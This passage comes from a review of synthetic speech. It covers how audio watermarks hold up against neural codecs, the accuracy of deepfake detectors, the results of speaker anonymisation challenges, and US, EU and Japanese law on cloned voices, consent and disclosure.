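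*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) measured how many watermarked clips three systems could still detect after different kinds of compression. DAC and TiCodec are neural codecs, and DAC keeps more detail at setting q9 than at q7.

| Compression | AudioSeal | WavMark | DeltaMark (the paper's own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| AAC | 100% | 100% | 100% |
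| DAC, q9 | 91% | 0% | 99.5% |
| DAC, q7 | 55% | 0% | 96.5% |
| TiCodec | 0% | 0% | 7% |

MP3 stores an approximation of the original sound, whereas a neural codec generates a new waveform from its codes. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) gives this as the reason watermarks added after generation get lost. The codes only need to hold what makes the speech sound right, so they can leave out an inaudible watermark. A clip can therefore lose its watermark when it passes through software that uses such a codec, even if no one is trying to remove it.

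Placing a watermark in a codec's latent space makes it more durable. DeltaMark was trained with one codec, EnCodec, and its watermarks also survived DAC, but hardly any survived TiCodec. *NeuMark* (2026), which places its watermark in the latent space of the SpeechTokenizer codec, reports better average robustness than waveform methods such as AudioSeal. All the systems it compared performed poorly when the audio's speed changed, which shifts the watermark's timing, and a codec with extreme compression still badly damaged the watermarks.

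Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again adds echo and noise and changes the balance of frequencies. A watermark that is always detected after MP3 compression may not survive this, so anyone who wants to use it to identify a cloned voice in a phone call or a filmed broadcast needs a separate test.

With open models, a bigger problem than the watermark's durability is that it's optional. Separate code usually adds the mark after the model has produced its audio, and the person running the model decides whether to use that code. A fraudster who ignores a legal duty to disclose synthetic speech is unlikely to add a watermark voluntarily. So although a watermark can show that a clip is synthetic, the lack of one doesn't show that a clip is real. Lee and colleagues add that watermarks work only after the fact, which doesn't help someone being deceived on the phone.

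### Detecting synthetic speech

Detectors don't need the forger's cooperation, because they look for traces that synthesis leaves in the sound. They are very accurate on fakes like those in their training data, for which *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports an equal error rate (EER) of 0.83%. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of missed fakes and false alarms are equal.

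Even a detector with this error rate would be hard to use on ordinary phone calls. If 10 of 10,000 calls were fake, it would probably catch all 10, but it would also raise about 83 false alarms, so only one alarm in nine would be correct.

Unfamiliar fakes are harder to detect. The same paper tested the detector on eight newer speech systems, using 157 real and 169 synthetic recordings, and found that it performed worse. The paper attributes this to the training data, from which the detector learned to rely on a few artefacts of particular vocoders. An attacker can choose a newer model or combine several, and more training examples won't cover every combination.

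Detectors also do worse on deepfakes found on the internet. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that the AUC of leading audio detectors was about 50% lower on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of deepfakes from social media and detection services, than on earlier tests. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a fake a higher suspicion score than a real recording. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a 50% drop from a near-perfect score, taken literally, would leave a detector no better than chance.

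The same paper notes that most detection research has used neutral, read speech. The steering methods described earlier produce emotional speech, on which detectors have been tested least. The paper also notes that most detectors analyse a complete file, whereas a person on the phone needs a warning during the call.

Newer detectors have improved on this without solving it. *ICLAD* (2026) gives an audio language model examples to compare with the suspicious clip, then combines the model's judgement with a specialised detector's. This combination did better on realistic fakes than specialised detectors alone, and needed no retraining. But *Teffic-Audio* (2026), published three months later, found limited evidence on how to build a detector that works across different kinds of recordings and fakes.

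### Replacing the speaker and keeping the words

Speaker anonymisation can use the latent space to change the voice in a recording while keeping the words. A call centre, for example, can then send its calls to an outside company for analysis without revealing who is speaking. This protects only the recordings that are anonymised. If someone's voicemail greeting is already public, anonymising their other calls won't prevent their voice from being cloned.

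Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, report on a 2024 competition with 36 such systems. One of the reference systems they provided works as follows:

1. It separates a recording into the spoken content, the pitch curve and a speaker embedding of 512 numbers.
2. It finds the 200 embeddings farthest from the speaker's in a pool of other people, and averages 100 of them chosen at random.
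3. It generates new speech from the original content and pitch with the averaged embedding.

Another reference system creates an artificial embedding instead, and multiplies the pitch and energy of every speech sound by a random number between 0.6 and 1.4 to hide the speaker's habits.

The privacy test measures how well an attacker can tell whether two anonymised recordings come from the same person. The attacker has access to the anonymisation system and trains a speaker-verification network on its output. A higher EER means better privacy, and at 50% the attacker can only guess. The table also shows word error rate and how well a classifier recognised four emotions, where guessing would score 25%.

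| Method | Attacker's EER | Word error rate | Emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Blending other people's speech features | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Neural codec with a new speaker vector | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| Random choice between transcription and voice conversion | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Transcribing the words and synthesising them again | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

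All the methods preserve the words well, but they tend to lose emotion as privacy improves. The last method gives almost perfect privacy because it passes on only the text, which contains little of the speaker's emotion. The codec system seems to avoid this trade-off, but its privacy score may be too high because its team didn't follow the rules for anonymising the attacker's training data.

*Why disentanglement-based speaker anonymization systems fail at preserving emotions?* (Gaznepoglu and Peters, 2025) investigates this failure in a system that replaces ECAPA-TDNN embeddings. After anonymisation, a classifier recognised only 3% of sad recordings as sad, down from 73%, and labelled about half of them angry. Some of this was classifier error, because artefacts in the synthetic speech resemble the acoustic signs of anger. But most of the loss came from the system's representation of the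 spoken content, which had been heavily processed to remove traces of the speaker.

With lighter processing, replacing the speaker embedding lowered overall emotion recognition only from 59% to 56%. With heavier processing, recognition after the replacement was 45%. But the lighter version gave less privacy, even against a weaker attacker than the competition's. Its equal error rate (EER) was 17% for women and 11% for men, compared with 24% and 27% for the heavier version. The details that convey emotion evidently also help to identify the speaker. In *EASY*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to separate emotion from identity by extracting identity, content and emotion one after another, and report better results than all the competition's reference systems.

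The privacy scores depend on the attacker. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) invited researchers to break some of the best anonymisation systems, and the strongest attacks lowered the EER by a relative 25–44%. A reduction of that size would lower an EER of 41.3% to between 23% and 31%. The attacks work partly because rhythm and the lengths of sounds can also identify a speaker, and a new embedding doesn't necessarily change them.

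*DP-VOXLET* (2026) anonymises speech with a provable guarantee, and reached an equal error rate of 41.2% on the 2024 test, with a word error rate of 3.4%. According to *LiveAnon* (2026), the 2026 test uses a stronger attacker, pretrained on a large amount of converted speech, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

Protection can also vary widely between people. One system in the 2024 competition had an EER of 34% for women but only 20% for men, and Tomashenko and colleagues warn that some individuals may remain easy to identify even when the overall score is good.

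## Law on consent, likeness and disclosure

A person may object to a synthetic voice because its maker used their recordings without permission, because it sounds like them, or because it deceives listeners. All three objections apply to a scam call that uses a clone of someone's voice. None may apply to a voice sampled from a model's latent space, or the voice may resemble a real person only by chance. What a claimant has to prove therefore depends largely on how the voice was made.

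### Voices cloned from a recording

In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, J. Paul Oetken (2025), a federal judge in New York, issued one of the most detailed US rulings on cloned voices. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say Lovo, a text-to-speech company, hired them through the freelance site Fiverr without identifying itself. It paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings that it said were for academic research, and Sage $400 for what it called test scripts for radio advertisements. It then offered subscribers clones of their voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". Oetken had to assume the actors' account was true because he was deciding only which claims could go ahead.

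The actors' strongest claim was under New York's Civil Rights Law. A claimant must show that the defendant used their voice in New York, for advertising or trade, without written consent. Lovo argued that the law covers digital replicas only of dead people, because a 2021 amendment mentions only those. Oetken disagreed, and also held that selling a voice under an invented name is no defence. The claimant doesn't have to be famous, so the law would protect Ruth if a company put her cloned voice in an advertisement. It probably wouldn't help her against a former boyfriend who posted a humiliating clone for free.

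Copyright law helped the actors much less. US copyright law allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, so the clones' output didn't infringe. Sage could still sue over Lovo's use of her actual recording in presentations to investors. Oetken dismissed the claim that training on the recordings infringed copyright, because the actors hadn't explained what training involves, but he let them try again. He also rejected their trademark claims because he saw their voices mainly as the service they sold, not as a sign of who provided it.

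The case may never produce a verdict. Lovo filed for bankruptcy, and Oetken paused the proceedings in May 2026, shortly before a hearing on another motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The company estimated its assets at about $245,000, a small sum for a proposed class of voice actors to share.

The ruling doesn't settle how much someone must change a cloned voice through latent control before it stops counting as a copy. Oetken distinguished copying a whole voice from borrowing single attributes such as tone or pitch. A clone of Ruth made to sound angry would almost certainly still count as a copy of her whole voice, since people would recognise her. If somebody also lowers the pitch, changes the accent and replaces the rhythm, listeners will at some point stop recognising Ruth, and her claim under this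 law will fail even though the voice began as her recording.

### Voices blended from several people

Lehrman and Sage alleged that their clones were direct copies, not composites of many voices. The distinction matters because a person whose voice makes up a small part of a blend may be unable to show that anyone would recognise it. Proportions alone don't decide whether someone has a claim. Krishnamurthy and Rattani's equal blends often passed a verification system as both original speakers, so a blend could in principle give two people a claim. But the legal test is whether people would recognise the voice, and a verification score is only indirect evidence of that.

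Contributors may object to how the maker obtained their data even if nobody can recognise them. If they recorded under a contract that allowed only research, a commercial blend could breach it. Illinois requires companies and individuals to get written consent before they collect a "voiceprint". A speaker embedding is arguably a voiceprint. If so, any violation happens when the encoder processes the recording, before any blending. Courts may disagree about embeddings used only to generate speech, not to identify anyone. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss a voiceprint claim against Meta in a related case about Messenger users.

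Training a model on many speakers raises the same problem on a larger scale. Book narrators and others are suing Google and Meta for allegedly using their voices to develop AI, and both companies asked judges to dismiss the suits in summer 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

A pending music case could show whether lawful training data is a defence to a likeness claim. The singer Jason Isbell and other musicians are suing Suno, an AI music company, in a federal court in Massachusetts. According to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), a newsletter that summarises the trade press, they object that users can type an artist's name and get songs that evoke the artist. Suno replies that it converts names into descriptions of genre, that the user is responsible for the prompt, and that nobody owns a style. It also says it trained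 its latest model only on licensed music, but the musicians allege that this model still imitates them. In November 2026 the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss because the musicians had replaced their complaint, so the court has not yet ruled on these arguments.

### Voices that merely sound like someone

David Greene, a former host on the US broadcaster NPR, alleges that the male host in Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcasts, has his voice. In *Greene v. Google* (Greene, 2026), he accuses Google of training on his recordings and also argues that the company deliberately imitated him "regardless of the precise technical means used". Google denies this and says the voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*, from the news digest Particle.news.

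Google tried to have the case treated as a copyright dispute, which would have kept it in federal court. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sent it back to California state court in July 2026 because he found that Greene's claims concern what NotebookLM produces, not what Google copied to build it (*Greene v. Google LLC*, 2026). Breyer relied on a 1988 case in which Ford hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler in a commercial, and he saw no reason to treat imitation by AI differently. In October, the state judge rejected Google's argument that the claims were legally insufficient, according to Coats (2026) in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. Neither judge has decided whether Google imitated Greene.

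To win under the Midler rule, Greene would have to show that his voice is distinctive and widely known, and that Google deliberately imitated it to sell a product. In the same 1988 decision, the court read California's publicity statute as covering a person's actual voice but not an imitation. So if Google's account of the hired actor is true, Greene's claim under that statute looks weaker than his claim under judge-made law.

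His technical evidence is also weaker than it may sound. A forensic company reported 53–60% confidence that Google had trained the model on his voice. But the company's scale runs from −100% to 100%, like a cosine similarity, so the figure is probably a speaker similarity of 0.53 to 0.60, not a probability. Such a score can show that two voices are alike, but not why they are alike. The company also found that other NPR hosts scored low, which helps to rule out a general public-radio manner as the explanation. Testing the actor and other men who sound like Greene would be more informative. If only one man in 100,000 scored that high, about 1,300 men in the United States would still do so.

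The Midler rule should usually protect someone who randomly samples a voice that happens to resemble Ruth's, because they didn't deliberately imitate her and she isn't widely known. This changes if someone keeps sampling until the voice sounds like a famous broadcaster. The numbers that define the voice could be identical in both cases, so a record of how the maker found it may matter more than the voice file.

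A Japanese court has put more weight on resemblance and profit. The actor Kenjiro Tsuda sued TikTok over more than 180 videos narrated in a voice like his, and the defence argued that the voice was AI-generated and only similar. On 30 September, the Tokyo District Court recognised that unauthorised use of a voice to exploit its commercial appeal can infringe publicity rights (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*). Tsuda still lost because the account had already closed. According to the Tokyo Ticker, the court didn't decide whether the videos had infringed his rights.

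### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act concerns deception, so its duties don't depend on whose voice is synthesized. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio must mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible, whether the voice is a clone or a sampled voice that resembles nobody. If a system talks to people, its provider must also design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

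Deployers, the people or organisations who use a system in a professional capacity, have a separate duty to tell the audience when audio is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places or events and falsely appears authentic. For satire and fiction, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's dates in July. Systems that came onto the market from 2 August 2026 had to mark their output immediately, while older ones had until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Both dates have now passed. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains that the extension for older systems was the only one in Article 50, so the duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since August.

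Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that audio already in circulation before 2 August doesn't need a mark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. For small companies, the Act sets the limit at the lower of the two.

### Artificial voices on the telephone

The main US rule on artificial voices in calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which prohibits using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to mobile phones unless the recipient has agreed or there is an emergency. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices, including clones, count as artificial. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading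 of this law, but a judge would probably still count a synthetic voice as artificial.

This rule requires consent from the person being called. A company could comply with it while using a clone of Ruth's voice that she never agreed to, and she would need a likeness claim to stop the company. Ruth's permission to clone her voice also doesn't allow anyone to use the clone to call people who haven't consented.

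After the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the FCC fined the political consultant who commissioned it $6 million for falsifying the caller's number. Officials can penalize the person behind a call this way without proving anything about the model, but only if investigators can find that person, which is much harder when a fraud ring operates from abroad.

### Who is responsible when weights are open

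An open licence doesn't exempt a developer from Article 50, but the marking duty applies to providers of AI *systems*, and a file of weights alone may count only as a model because it needs further software before anyone can use it. A developer who publishes a complete speech program is more clearly a provider, as is a company that builds an app around somebody else's weights and offers it under its own name. Either can include a watermark by default, but users can remove it. Because the Act qualifies the duty by technical feasibility, it is open to argument how much the developer should have done to prevent removal.

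US likeness law mostly concerns the use of a person's likeness, so the developer of a general model is hard to hold liable unless it also sells or advertises somebody's voice, as Lovo allegedly did. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, also makes people liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. Kokoro's main purpose is to read text aloud, so publishing it should be safe. But a voice table fitted to a famous singer and uploaded under her name has hardly any purpose except to reproduce her voice. Its maker may therefore face more liability than the developer of the model it runs on, although courts would first have to accept that a table of numbers is a tool.

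Websites have no marking duty under Article 50 just for hosting models and voice files. The EU's Digital Services Act does require hosts to provide a way to report illegal content, and they can lose their protection from liability if they know about such content and leave it up. In the United States, a federal law, Section 230, shields hosts from many claims over what users upload, but not from intellectual-property claims. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity counts as intellectual property, so a host could be liable for a voice file in Pennsylvania but not for the same file in California.

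Most of the remaining duties fall on the user. In the EU, anyone who publishes a deepfake for work has to disclose that it is artificial, but a person who plays with a voice clone at home isn't a deployer under the AI Act. In the United States, anyone who makes robocalls needs the recipients' consent. Placing these duties on users is sensible for honest users, because the law can identify them, but it gives victims little help against anonymous ones.

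### How strong voice rights should be

One argument for stronger rights is that existing ones have gaps. New York's law covers only commercial use, the Midler rule protects only well-known voices, and the musicians suing Suno have to rely on the separate laws of more than a dozen states. Oetken observed that AI may make appropriation worse, because a short sample can allegedly produce a clone that can say anything, forever. Unauthorised cloning also undercuts people who license their voices, as the actors Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey have done with ElevenLabs.

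The NO FAKES bill, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a federal right for everyone, famous or not, to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. It would require platforms to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint, and would make people liable for tools designed primarily to produce such replicas. Faster removal would help a person whose voice has been copied more than a lawsuit that is still unresolved when the company being sued closes.

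Critics worry that platforms would remove legitimate parody. The bill makes exceptions for satire, news and commentary, but platforms would have to apply them quickly to large numbers of complaints. A platform could be liable for leaving up a doubtful clip but would lose very little by removing a legitimate parody, so it would probably remove too much.

Automatic enforcement could also hurt people who depend on synthetic speech. A patient who tries to recreate their lost voice from memory may end up with one that resembles a stranger's, and has no old recording to prove it is theirs. A platform that blocked voices by similarity score could flag the wrong people, as Lertpetchpun and colleagues' filter did, and take away someone's only means of speaking.

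People who naturally sound like someone else have a similar objection. Oetken warned that Lehrman and Sage's trademark theory would let them sue a new voice actor who happens to sound like one of them. He also pointed out that people can sign away rights in their identity. A court stopped Jacques Cousteau's granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business because he had assigned the rights to a society. The NO FAKES bill limits this danger by capping licences for living adults at ten years.

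These are good reasons not to make resemblance alone unlawful, but they are weak objections to a right that also requires deliberate imitation or use of the person's recordings. Such a rule wouldn't restrict the newcomer or the patient, and it would still cover Lovo's alleged conduct. Its weakness is that claimants need evidence of what the maker did. Greene can ask a court to order Google to produce its records, but a maker who found a voice by random search on a laptop may not have kept any.
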